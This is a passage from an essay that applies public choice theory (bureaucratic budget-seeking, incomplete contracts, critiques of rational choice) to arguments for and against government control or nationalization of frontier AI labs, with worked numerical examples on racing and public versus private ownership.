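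Niskanen thought the government of his day made this worse, because its limits on new agencies and reformers' passion for merging similar ones seemed "diabolically designed to reduce the competition among bureaus". He wanted agencies to be free to take over one another's work, with the legislature moving money to whichever performed best. He also suggested hiring private firms, or paying an agency's top staff more if they delivered the same output on a smaller budget. Both require good measures of output, which would be hard to find for AI safety research.

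In Miller and Moe's bargaining model, neither competition nor private contracting necessarily improves the outcome. A centralized American project would still have some rivals, because Chinese labs would go on releasing models. Outsiders could compare these with the government's models only if it let them test those.

### When the mechanisms conflict

The argument from lopsided blame implies that a state AI program will do too little, while the argument from budget-seeking implies that it will do too much. A race with China would push toward scale, because the legislature would value the agency's output more. If the 100 in the first example rises to 120, the best output rises from 20 models to 25, but the agency's output rises from 40 to 50. Niskanen therefore expected agencies to promote the need for their own work, for instance by describing it as a military "requirement". A race could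 also reverse the blame, because if voters and the president cared most about falling behind, delay would be the visible failure and cautious officials would be at risk.

An agency can also be both too large and too cautious, since size and caution concern different decisions. A hypothetical AI agency might build more data centers than it needs, because construction would increase its budget, and then refuse to let hospitals use the models it trains there, because release would only expose it to blame. Taxpayers would pay for an oversized program and see few of the benefits.

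A theory that predicts both excess scale and excess caution can explain almost any outcome after the fact. It is testable only if its proponents specify in advance which decisions each mechanism governs. Budget-seeking should lead to excess scale in things a legislature pays for, so the number of warheads in nuclear weapons programs is a useful test. Lopsided blame should lead to excess caution where one identifiable official has to sign an approval.

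### Do officials really want bigger budgets?

Niskanen became dissatisfied with the assumption that officials maximize their budgets. In an obituary, *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, his former student Weimer (2013) recalled that Niskanen was troubled by the model's usual result, in which agencies produce too much but do it efficiently, because it didn't fit the inefficiency he had seen in government. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger suggested a different goal in 1974, and Niskanen adopted a version of it the next year. He assumed that officials want a large discretionary budget, the difference between the money the agency receives and the lowest cost of doing its work.

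An agency's discretionary budget is the difference between its funding and the minimum cost of its work. In a private firm, the equivalent difference is profit, and the manager often gets a share. An official can't legally take it as income and so benefits in other ways, such as extra staff, better offices or less pressure to make everyone work hard. Officials also have a reason to hide the discretionary budget, since legislators who knew about it would cut next year's funding.

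In the first example, an agency that cared only about its discretionary budget would train 20 models, the best number. But it would charge 1,600 for work that costs 800 and spend the difference on itself, so the public would again gain nothing. Niskanen concluded that an agency with this goal might also produce too little.

By 1996, Niskanen wanted to drop the assumption that officials maximize their budgets. He suspected that his years as a defense analyst had misled him, since military officers win promotion only within their own service and so have more reason than other officials to want it to grow. Other research had found only a weak link between officials' salaries and their agencies' budgets. He also accepted that legislators actively bargain with agencies, threatening closer scrutiny to get part of the discretionary budget, for example as jobs and contracts in their districts, which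 leaves neither side much reason to cut waste.

Niskanen allowed for "zealots", a term he took from Anthony Downs for officials devoted to their agency's work. Zealots have a reason to cut waste because that leaves more money for the work. AI safety researchers who joined a state project out of conviction might behave like this. Niskanen, who had been a zealot for efficiency in government, thought zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who benefit from the waste.

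Tests by other scholars have produced different results. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects research on budget figures, on how public employees vote and on whether the model applies in Europe. Weimer calls the record of the first two decades "mixed", partly because any test depends on an assumption about how closely legislators supervise an agency.

A 1996 survey of senior American government executives is evidence against the idea that officials favor spending in general. Government Executive (2002) reported that the executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programs, the environment and foreign aid. Fewer than 10 percent wanted more money for Social Security, compared with 47 percent of the public. But someone who runs one program may well be frugal about the other 14, so the survey is weaker evidence about what executives want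 for their own agencies.

The most developed alternative comes from the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, who argued in 1991 that senior officials would rather shape their agencies than enlarge them. They want interesting, high-status work close to ministers and gain little from a large budget that mostly pays for routine services, so they may accept cuts and hand the routine work to other bodies. On this view, the leaders of a hypothetical American AI program would keep a small staff to advise the president and leave the data centers and training runs to contractors. The danger is that they would neglect the technical work that most needs supervision.

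From 1988, the British government moved much of its routine work into separate bodies called Next Steps agencies, which provided a test of Dunleavy's model. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (2000), Marsh, Smith and Richards interviewed 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They concluded that the model improves on budget maximization but has serious flaws. Politicians rather than officials had driven the reform. Some officials enjoyed management, and senior civil servants ended up doing more of it rather than less. The sample overrepresented the highest ranks, and officials may misremember their motives or present them favorably. However, Dunleavy expected these senior officials to have the most power to reshape their departments.

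Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, argues that incentives depend on the type of agency. Senior officials may supply too much in some agencies, such as defense, and create queues or cut too deeply in others, such as welfare. A military AI project would be closer to defense, and a public service offering AI models to citizens might be closer to welfare.

The claim that officials enlarge every agency until the public gains nothing has failed these tests. There is more support for the narrower claim that officials often spend more than they need to, because overseers don't know the true cost and nobody involved can keep the savings. This claim would apply most strongly to a classified, centralized project that had no domestic rivals and that Congress was afraid to interrupt.

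Niskanen didn't think these problems were unique to government. After working at Ford, he concluded that managers of large private firms also depart from their owners' interests, although he thought competition limited this. He also couldn't say how much of the waste in government came from politicians and how much from officials, and he compared the question to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting. Reorganizing a wasteful AI agency would therefore achieve little if the legislators who funded it were benefiting from the same waste.

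## The case for state control of advanced AI

Many people who want government to build or own frontier AI agree that agencies waste money. They think private development has worse faults, but they disagree about what those faults are, and some of their arguments contradict one another.

### Security and command

The best-known forecast of a government takeover is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project working toward superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He said he was mainly predicting that officials would step in, whether or not they would do it well.

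Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the risk that AI models will be stolen. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence would decide wars, so Chinese spies would make those files a top priority and no start-up could keep them safe. Protecting them would mean vetting and monitoring researchers, making them work in secure rooms, limiting their freedom to leave, and defending data centers against physical attack. He thought this required the state, and that security was almost enough on its own to justify a government project.

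He also worried that the head of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies put their armies under elected governments and, to prevent abuse, rely on courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders, not on companies with nuclear arsenals of their own.

A centralized project could come about through soft nationalization, without a formal takeover. Aschenbrenner expected labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He admitted that governments have poor incentives and called the project's competence perhaps the most important open question. He also suggested that the Senate should confirm its key officials, because a program kept secret from Congress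 would lack the checks he was relying on.

No such project exists in December 2026, although his deadline hasn't passed. His forecasts about the technology have done better. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that counts several of them as fulfilled, including the one that Chinese spies would target AI companies. Aschenbrenner had expected the discovery of Chinese infiltration to help trigger the project, but so far it hasn't. He has also brought forward his date for superintelligence, from 2030 in the essay to 2028 in the investor letter that Dina (2026) describes in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. But as of September, Congress had done little to restrain the industry, and President Trump was resisting calls from the heads of several labs for oversight, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders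 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The security argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If rivals are only a few months behind and publish their models, a thief gains little by stealing an American one. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of a few months could decide a military conflict. Advocates of state control also have to show that the state must run the research to guard it. Agencies could protect a private lab's buildings and vet its staff under a contract, but restricting researchers' freedom to quit would be much harder without making them part of a government program.

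### Democratic ownership

Other advocates care more about whom AI serves. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose nationalizing the two companies only if they fail financially. They doubt that the companies can stay profitable, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, the best models are so alike that prices fall, and Chinese and open-source competitors give similar models away.

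If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing it. Local or regional bodies would own the computing side and run it like a water or electricity utility, with regulated rates. The public could then inspect the models, advertisers couldn't pay to influence them, and labs would no longer duplicate one another's training runs. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, researchers' pay would fall toward civil service levels, and anyone who objected could leave.

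Schneier and Sanders end their plan by calling the companies "too valuable to let die", which raises the problem of the soft budget constraint, in which companies spend less carefully because they expect to be rescued. Their plan reduces this danger by making a rescue unpleasant for executives and shareholders, who would then try to avoid it. Chip suppliers and construction firms would have less to fear from a rescue, because the new agency would still need them.

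An earlier article on Schneier's website, *Build AI by the People, for the People*, recommended creating a public program without waiting for a collapse. It conceded that political constraints and weaker competition might make public AI worse and slower to improve, but argued that broad access would outweigh these drawbacks. It also rejected the cheaper option of buying models from companies, because a buyer doesn't see or control how a company trains them.

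The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over AI companies while they are still valuable. In his October column, he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cited a draft bill backed by Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion in damage. He also cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He argued that people who believe such things and keep building AI shouldn't be in charge.

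Some readers took the column for a bailout plan, partly because France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a handful of owners has the final say, and he thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control.

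The Act is a weak basis for confiscation because it no longer lets the government requisition property. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Courts usually base compensation on market value, so a lawful seizure would be cheap only if the company were worth little, as in the collapse that Schneier and Sanders imagine.

The security and ownership arguments rest on different beliefs about the technology. Schneier and Sanders call the goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence "fanciful" and want public labs to concentrate on useful products. Aschenbrenner and Ackerman want control because they think the technology is extremely dangerous. The utility plan, with its open models and regional owners, would be reckless if Aschenbrenner is right about the risk of theft.

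### A public program beside private labs

Government could also build its own AI and leave the private labs in business. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, proposes publicly owned data centers and models, staffed by public employees. It combines this with the kind of rules governments have long applied to railroads and utilities. For example, American law once barred railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried, because a railroad could have ruined rival mines by overcharging them. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from favoring its own AI models.

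Their main concern is dependence on a single supplier, whose price a government can't easily refuse and whose owner can obstruct policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over Ukraine's war effort. A government with its own engineers could judge whether a bid was fair and, if not, do the work itself. Having both a public program and private labs answers part of Niskanen's criticism of agencies, because Congress could compare the program's costs with those of the labs, and the labs' prices with the cost of public work.

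Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that private companies invest too little in AI safety, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Government researchers would need their own frontier models to study the most dangerous systems. If a system with catastrophic abilities appeared, Sitaraman and Pascal would want public employees to encounter it first. Under government control, it would probably be in a closed facility, and the people running it would have less commercial reason to release it. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

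But public employees will encounter such a system first only if the public program is ahead of the private labs. The federal AI initiative that the paper treats as a promising start had a budget request of $455 million. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. A smaller program could still test other developers' models, but a company would encounter a dangerous system first. The program would also do little to slow the private labs down, because they would go on competing.

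Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, would spend far more. In Lawfare, they opposed a secret military project and proposed an open civilian one modeled on the Apollo program. At its height, Apollo cost about as much, relative to the economy, as $100 billion a year would today. They think AI will be useful almost everywhere, like electricity, and that the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. They argue that secrecy would slow AI's spread, make the public suspicious and encourage an arms race with China.

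Their program would pay for safety research, power plants, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect, and for diplomacy with China. It would also create offices to help small businesses adopt AI, modeled on agricultural extension, whose county agents gave rise to the Farm Bureau lobby. A similar lobby might make it hard for Congress to end any part of the program that failed.

### Racing and uncompensated harm

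The economic argument is that labs bear only part of the harm they cause, and competition makes this worse by putting more careful labs at a disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the company and Anthropic are racing each other toward superintelligence by automating AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that companies will succeed in this by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent.

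In a simple version of the race, two labs share a market worth $10 billion, and each decides whether to spend three months testing its next model. If both or neither test, each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, it earns $2 billion and its faster rival earns $8 billion. Skipping the tests brings a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. The lab responsible would lose only the $10 billion it is worth, because a company can't pay out more than that. So skipping the tests has an expected cost of $100 million for the lab and $5 billion for society.

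| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Lab skips the tests | $7.9 billion | $4.9 billion |

The table shows one lab's expected earnings. The lab earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both labs skip them. Each ends up $100 million worse off than if both had tested, and together they impose about $10 billion of expected harm, almost all of it on other people. This may be one reason why heads of labs ask Congress for rules while continuing to compete, since a rule that binds everyone costs each lab less than being careful alone.

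A law that made both labs test would solve this problem without state ownership. Aschenbrenner objects that the law would be too slow once AI starts to speed up its own development. He imagined officials having to choose, on unclear evidence, between delaying a training run for three months and staying ahead of a Chinese project that had stolen American work. A single national project could make that choice without waiting for competitors to agree. But it would end only the race among American labs, and fear of China could push the project's managers to skip the tests too.

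### What a contract can't specify

A law or contract can require safety tests, but it can't easily require people to look hard for problems. A contract that can't specify or enforce everything that matters is called incomplete. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the standard analysis of how incomplete contracts affect the choice between public and private provision, with prisons as its main example.

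One of their cases is an immigration detention center in New Jersey run by ESMOR. The company won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. The contract described what kind of guards to hire, but its wording allowed people who had only guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also broke the contract outright by neglecting the guards' training, and the government did little about it. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues had only a few such cases and said that no systematic evidence on prison quality existed.

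In their model, a manager runs a facility and can put effort into two things. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does harm *b*(*e*) that the contract doesn't cover. Effort *i* on improving quality brings a gain *β*(*i*). Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the total gain to society is

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private manager owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. He therefore keeps all the savings and ignores the harm. The government won't pay extra for better quality unless it agrees to a new price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The private manager chooses *e* and *i* to maximize

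*c*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)/2 − *e* − *i*

A public manager needs the government's approval for either change, so they bargain over the whole result, including the harm. But the government can also replace him and use some of his ideas without him. If *λ* is the share of the gains that can't happen without him, he gets half of that share, and he maximizes

(*λ*/2) × [*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

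He has no reason to cut corners recklessly, but he also has little reason to do anything else.

Suppose that effort *e* on cutting costs saves 4√*e* but does harm of 3√*e*, and that effort *i* on improving quality gains 4√*i*. Suppose also that *λ* is 0.5, so that the public manager keeps a quarter of the gains. The private manager cuts costs until another unit of effort saves only 1, which happens at *e* = 4. This saves 8, takes 4 in effort and does harm of 6, a net loss to society of 2. He sets *i* = 1, which gains 4 for an effort of 1, a net gain of 3. Society's total net gain under the private manager is 1.

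The public manager keeps a quarter of the net benefit from cutting costs, which is only √*e*, so he makes little effort to cut them. He sets *e* = 1/64, for a gain to society of about 0.11. He also does less to improve quality, setting *i* = 1/4, for a gain of 1.75. The total gain is about 1.86, which is higher than under private ownership.

| Harm from cutting costs | Gain from quality work | Private | Public | Best possible |
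|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3√*e* | 4√*i* | 1.0 | 1.86 | 4.25 |
| 1√*e* | 4√*i* | 5.0 | 2.73 | 6.25 |
| 3√*e* | 6√*i* | 4.75 | 4.05 | 9.25 |

If the harm falls to 1√*e*, private ownership does much better than state ownership. With the other numbers unchanged, they do equally well when the harm is about 2.5√*e*. The last row keeps the harm high but makes quality work more valuable, and private ownership does better again. So the model favors the state when cutting corners is very harmful and innovation matters less. In frontier AI, the harm from cutting corners and the value of innovation are both large, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which row is closest.

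Some features of AI would help the state more than the example suggests. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the money it saves. People who fear an AI catastrophe believe that skipping a cheap test could do enormous harm, which would increase the state's advantage. Leading AI researchers are also hard to replace, and if they were irreplaceable (*λ* = 1), the public total in the first row would rise from 1.86 to 3.19. However, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the assumption that public managers are easier to replace, and traces their weak incentives to softer budgets instead. If so, hiring irreplaceable researchers wouldn't be enough to make a state lab work hard.

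Competition strengthens the case for private control. The economic model has a single buyer, the government, while frontier labs sell to millions of customers who can leave if a product gets worse. But Hart and colleagues note that competition restrains corner-cutting only where customers can judge quality. Customers can tell whether an AI model writes good code but not whether it would help someone build a biological weapon, whose victims might never have been customers.

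In defense, they favor private companies for developing weapons, because buyers can test whether a weapon meets its specifications and new ideas are very valuable. But they favor public ownership of the armed forces and nuclear weapons, because a private owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid more. The government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract, which might be too late. Frontier AI is like a weapon still under development, but a finished superintelligence might be more like an army. That possibility gives Aschenbrenner's worry about private command an economic basis.

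### Officials and investors

Hart and colleagues begin by assuming that the official represents the public perfectly, which public choice theorists deny. They then relax the assumption and find that self-interest can distort the choice between public and private provision in either direction. A politician who takes bribes prefers to privatize, because a company will pay him for a profitable contract. A future public manager will pay him nothing, because the government could replace that manager before he signed anything. A politician who rewards supporters with jobs prefers to keep the work in-house, even when a company would do it better.

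Opponents of state control reply that public ownership only moves the incentive problem from executives to officials. In the race between two labs, an official who skips a test might lose their job, which is an even smaller loss relative to a $500 billion accident than the lab's $10 billion.

Advocates answer that investors have already captured the labs. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, set up their companies because they distrusted commercial AI, and argue that market incentives then turned both into ordinary corporations guarding their value to investors. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put its mission first, but when it fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, he returned within days. Investors have a right to influence a company, so they don't need to do it covertly, as a lobby steering a regulator might.

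This reply weakens the case for leaving AI to companies, but it doesn't show that officials would do better. That depends largely on how quickly outsiders can notice a bad decision and remove the people who made it. Voters can punish a president only for failures they hear about, so the argument from democratic accountability supports an open program like the one Chessen and Martell propose much better than a classified project. But Aschenbrenner's security argument requires the secrecy that would keep voters from finding out about failures.

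## What critics say against public choice theory

Advocates of state control can accept everything that Olson and Niskanen wrote about government and still prefer state control to control by private labs. Other critics, many of them political scientists, reject the theory itself. Some think it is wrong about what motivates people in politics, and others think its supporters have never tested it properly.

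### Are people in politics selfish?

In a 1987 essay in *The Public Interest*, Steven Kelman, who taught public management at Harvard, argued that public choice theorists overlook the power of ideas to defeat interests. He pointed to the American health, safety and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organized industries, even though most of the people who benefited had no lobby. These laws are a bigger problem for Stigler's theory than for Olson's, because Olson had already accepted that organized industries often lose on broad national questions. Kelman also feared that scholars who describe politics as selfish help make it so.

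The Swedish political scientist Leif Lewin collected evidence more systematically in a book published in Swedish in 1988 and in English in 1991. Drawing on other scholars' studies, he concluded that voters don't vote mainly out of financial self-interest, politicians don't mainly seek votes, and officials don't mainly seek larger budgets.

Lewin's evidence on voters came mostly from surveys in the United States and Western Europe. Governments tend to lose votes in a recession, but election totals don't show whether the people who lost income are punishing the government or voters in general are worried about the country. Surveys can distinguish between these explanations, and he found that most supported worry about the country.

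For politicians, Lewin looked at the timing of economic policy. A government that cared only about votes might be expected to stimulate the economy before each election and leave painful cuts until afterward. Studies of the United States, Germany and Britain found no convincing sign of this pattern. Lewin also cited an estimate that workers made up 78 percent of the Swedish Social Democrats' voters but would have been only 21 percent if the party had sought as many votes as possible. He inferred that its leaders had put class, ideology and their ties to the unions ahead of votes. He had less evidence on officials, but argued that politicians limit budgets and that doing a good job is a surer way to promotion than trying to enlarge an agency.

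*Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics*, a review in VoegelinView, accepted many of these findings but not Lewin's conclusions. A worker who always votes for a labor party may be serving his own interests, even though his vote doesn't follow his income. And if voters dislike the deficits that a pre-election boom causes, a government that wanted only votes would avoid such a boom. Damgaard (1990), in *Det gemensamma basta*, a review of the Swedish edition, thought Lewin's findings were probably correct but objected that refuting selfishness doesn't prove that public spirit prevails. Voters may also watch the national economy because it is a good guide to their own prospects.

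Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, conceded that voters, politicians and officials are often public-spirited, but argued that this changes little. A voter who wants only what is best for the country has as little influence on an election as a selfish one, and so as little reason to study policy. Officials who run a school program usually believe that they could help more children with more money, and the legislators who oversee them often agree, so the budget can grow without anybody being cynical. He added that federal spending per person, in 2010 dollars, rose from $5,500 in 1970 to $12,300 in 2010, though he admitted that voters may have wanted this.

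FEE's *Public Choice* (1988), an article from a free-market foundation, points out that public choice theory can also explain why people vote on principle. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, supporting a tax that would cost her $500 a year costs her, on average, a two-hundredth of a cent a year. An official who must give up a $20,000 promotion to report a fault in an AI model loses the full $20,000. Lewin's evidence about voters is therefore a poor guide to what officials will do when honesty is expensive.

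### Explaining votes after the fact

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, both then at Yale, attacked the evidence for the theory rather than its assumptions about motives. Their *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) covers the wider family of models in which people consistently pursue their goals, including those of public choice. They complained that researchers who use these models adjust them after they fail, look for evidence that fits and ignore competing explanations.

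One of their main examples is voting. In the standard model, a person votes only if

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit to that person if the preferred side wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. Dowding, in *Is it Rational to Vote*, cites 0.00006 as a generous estimate of *p* for an American presidential election. Even if the right winner were worth $10,000 to a voter, voting would then be worth 60 cents. The estimate assumes that each voter is exactly as likely to choose one candidate as the other. If the probability is 49.9 percent instead of 50, *p* falls to about 10⁻⁹⁰. The model therefore predicts that almost nobody will vote, yet millions do.

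In 1968, the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, *D*, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. In their model, people vote if *p* × *B* + *D* > *C*. The model fits actual turnout, but it would fit any turnout, because a researcher can infer whatever *D* is needed from the number of people who voted. Green and Shapiro regarded such changes as a way to protect a theory from evidence against it.

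Bernard Grofman, a defender of the approach, replied that the model should be expected to predict how turnout responds to changes in *p*, *B* or *C*, not how many people vote. This version fits the evidence better. Dowding reports that 28 of 33 studies found higher turnout in close elections, where *p* is larger. Turnout also falls when *C* is higher, for example because of a poll tax or a long journey to the polling station. But the effect of closeness is small, and it may arise because parties campaign harder in close races. Studies are almost evenly divided on whether people vote more in small electorates, where each vote counts for more, with seven for and six against.

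In his newspaper column *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, Shapiro dismissed the retreat to predictions that hold "other things equal". He joked that, on those terms, height raises a person's chance of hitting the moon. The joke is unfair to the turnout studies, which measured real effects, but it does apply to a prediction about a small influence when larger ones decide the outcome.

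Johnson's *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory* (1996) grants that rational choice theorists had built models faster than they tested them. But it argues that scholars can judge a theory only against a rival, and that Green and Shapiro offered none. It also argues that when a model fails, researchers should check whether they misdescribed people's goals or information before giving up the assumption of rationality. Munger recalls an exchange from this debate in which the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle said that a wing-walker should never let go of one thing before having hold of another. Green and Shapiro replied that this was good advice only if the plane was in the air. Jeffrey Friedman's *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996) collects thirteen essays on the dispute, with a rejoinder from Green and Shapiro.

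The lack of a rival theory is a good reason for scholars to keep working on an existing one, but a weaker reason for a government to rely on its forecasts. Congress does not need a better general theory of politics to doubt a prediction that a state AI lab will train twice as many models as it should.

### Elections as a market

The economist Donald Wittman accepted that people in politics are rational and self-interested but denied that government therefore fails. In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), he argued that "democratic markets work as well as economic markets". A challenger gains votes by exposing an incumbent's waste, much as a company gains customers by undercutting an expensive rival. Voters needn't study every policy, because candidates have a reason to inform them and parties have reputations to protect. Wittman thought that if public choice theorists trust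 competition to discipline companies whose customers know little about engineering, they should trust it to discipline politicians too.

Wittman's *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) extended the argument to Congress, agencies and pressure groups. A critical reviewer for the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the book claims only that political and economic markets both "work well", which is weaker than saying they work equally well. The reviewer also complained that Wittman never gives a clear standard of efficiency.

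The economist Donald Boudreaux objected that in politics an organized group can profit by taking wealth from people who aren't organized, while in a market people gain only by producing something. Munger objected that political parties can write the rules they compete under. Coke and Pepsi might like a law that allowed only two soft drinks, but they can't pass one, whereas Democrats and Republicans have written state election laws that keep out new parties.

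Elections also make voters judge many policies at once. A voter who likes a president's tax policy and dislikes his AI program has one vote for both, while a customer can drop an AI product and keep everything else she buys. However, Boudreaux's description of markets doesn't fit a lab that profits from an unsafe model while other people bear the harm. Those people may have no purchases to withdraw, but many of them can vote. Competition for votes can therefore restrain some dangers that competition for customers doesn't, if voters find out about them.

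### Who takes government jobs

Kelman fears that cynical descriptions of government can do damage, which raises the question of who applies for public work and why. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Public Choice*, the theory assumes that people in politics have the same motives as people buying steak or a car. But people choose their jobs, and some want to serve the public more than others do. Researchers call this wish public service motivation, and two field experiments have tested how pay and advertising affect it.

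In 2011, the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents to find faults in public services in poor and often violent regions and work with local authorities to fix them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. Announcements at 65 randomly chosen sites offered 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, and those at the other 41 offered 3,750 pesos. In all, 2,254 people applied and took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

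J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* reports that higher pay attracted better applicants. On average, they had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on intelligence, enough to move an average applicant to about the 58th percentile. They also scored slightly higher on public service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations, so the higher pay did not drive away people who wanted to serve the public. It also raised the share of people who accepted an offer from 43 percent to 58 percent. The study did not measure how well anyone did the job.

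Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues measured this in Zambia in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020). In 2010, the health ministry was recruiting for the new post of community health assistant, and its officials worried that people drawn by a civil service career would care less about their neighbors. The researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group advertised a career that could lead to nursing and other senior posts, while posters in the other read, "Want to serve your community?"

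All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so any later difference in their work would come from who had applied. To check this, the researchers had each recruit divide 50 beans among cards that named benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts gave career opportunities 38 percent more weight than the others. After training, the two groups answered alike.

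The career posters drew applicants who were on average more talented but less concerned for others. But the most talented applicants in both groups cared equally about helping people, and the selection panels mostly chose them. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health center, and the share of children under five who were underweight was 25 percent lower.

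A simplified version of the researchers' model explains why the best applicants were equally motivated. Suppose a job is worth *M* + *s* × *a* to someone with talent *a* and concern for others *s*, where *s* runs from 0 to 1 and *M* is the value of pay and promotion, and suppose their best alternative is worth 2*a*. With *M* = 6, people of talent 5 apply only if *s* is at least 0.8, and the most talented applicant has *a* = 6 and *s* = 1. If *M* rises to 9, people of talent 5 apply with *s* as low as 0.2, which lowers the average *s*. But the most talented applicant now has *a* = 9 and still *s* = 1, because someone with such good alternatives would apply only if she cared a great deal about others.

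This result depends on the panel picking the best applicants. If it chose at random, higher rewards could bring in people who were more talented but less concerned for others. Ashraf and colleagues also mention a contrary finding from a 2019 study by the economist Erika Deserranno, in which the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a job with a nongovernmental organization that combined health promotion with commercial work.

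The experiments count against the assumption that government workers have one fixed set of motives. But they give Kelman less support, because the poster that appealed to ambition attracted better public servants than the one that appealed to service.

### Designing for the worst officeholder

Critics accuse public choice theorists of being one-sided when they cite selfish officials as a reason to leave things to private firms. If officials and company executives are the same kind of people, the theory also predicts trouble in companies, as Niskanen accepted after working at Ford. A lab head who skips a safety test to beat a rival is as self-interested as an official who hides a fault. Demsetz's rule that real institutions should be compared with each other means applying the same assumption to governments and firms.

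Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended the theory differently. In a 1988 article excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), they wrote that its "hardheaded, realistic, indeed cynical" model is morally defensible when the aim is to improve the rules of politics. The model then works as a precaution, so it needn't describe the typical official. The economists Farrant and Paganelli trace this idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim but his private interest.

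The precaution can be worth taking even if bad officials are rare. Suppose an official has unlimited power to halt the release of AI models. A conscientious official uses it to prevent a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of harm, which is worth $5 billion on average. A corrupt one uses it to ruin the president's opponents and reward his friends, at a cost of $100 billion. If strict limits would prevent both the good and the harm, they are worthwhile when the chance *q* of a corrupt official satisfies

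*q* × 100 > (1 − *q*) × 5

This holds whenever *q* is above about 5 percent. Even if Lewin were right about 19 officials out of 20, the benefits of the limits would still roughly equal their downsides.

Whether limits on government power are worthwhile depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of an accident is 20 percent instead of 1 percent, a conscientious official prevents $100 billion of expected harm, and limits are worthwhile only if more than half of officials are corrupt. Rules designed for the worst officials can therefore be bad for society, because they may also stop a conscientious official from preventing an accident.

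Hume's maxim also applies to the head of an AI lab. Someone who supposed every lab head a knave would want to give the state more power, including inspectors, a license it could withdraw and an official who could stop a release. Madison, whom Munger quotes on this point, wanted ambition "to counteract ambition", and the same approach to AI would let the state and the labs check each other. This is an argument against letting any one person, whether a chief executive or a president, control the most capable systems when nobody can stop them, but it doesn't favor private ownership over public ownership.

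Brennan and Buchanan's defense justifies writing rules, as a precaution, as if officials were selfish, but it does not show that officials will behave that way. A claim that a state AI program would waste half its budget needs evidence about how such programs have behaved.

### What the criticisms change for AI

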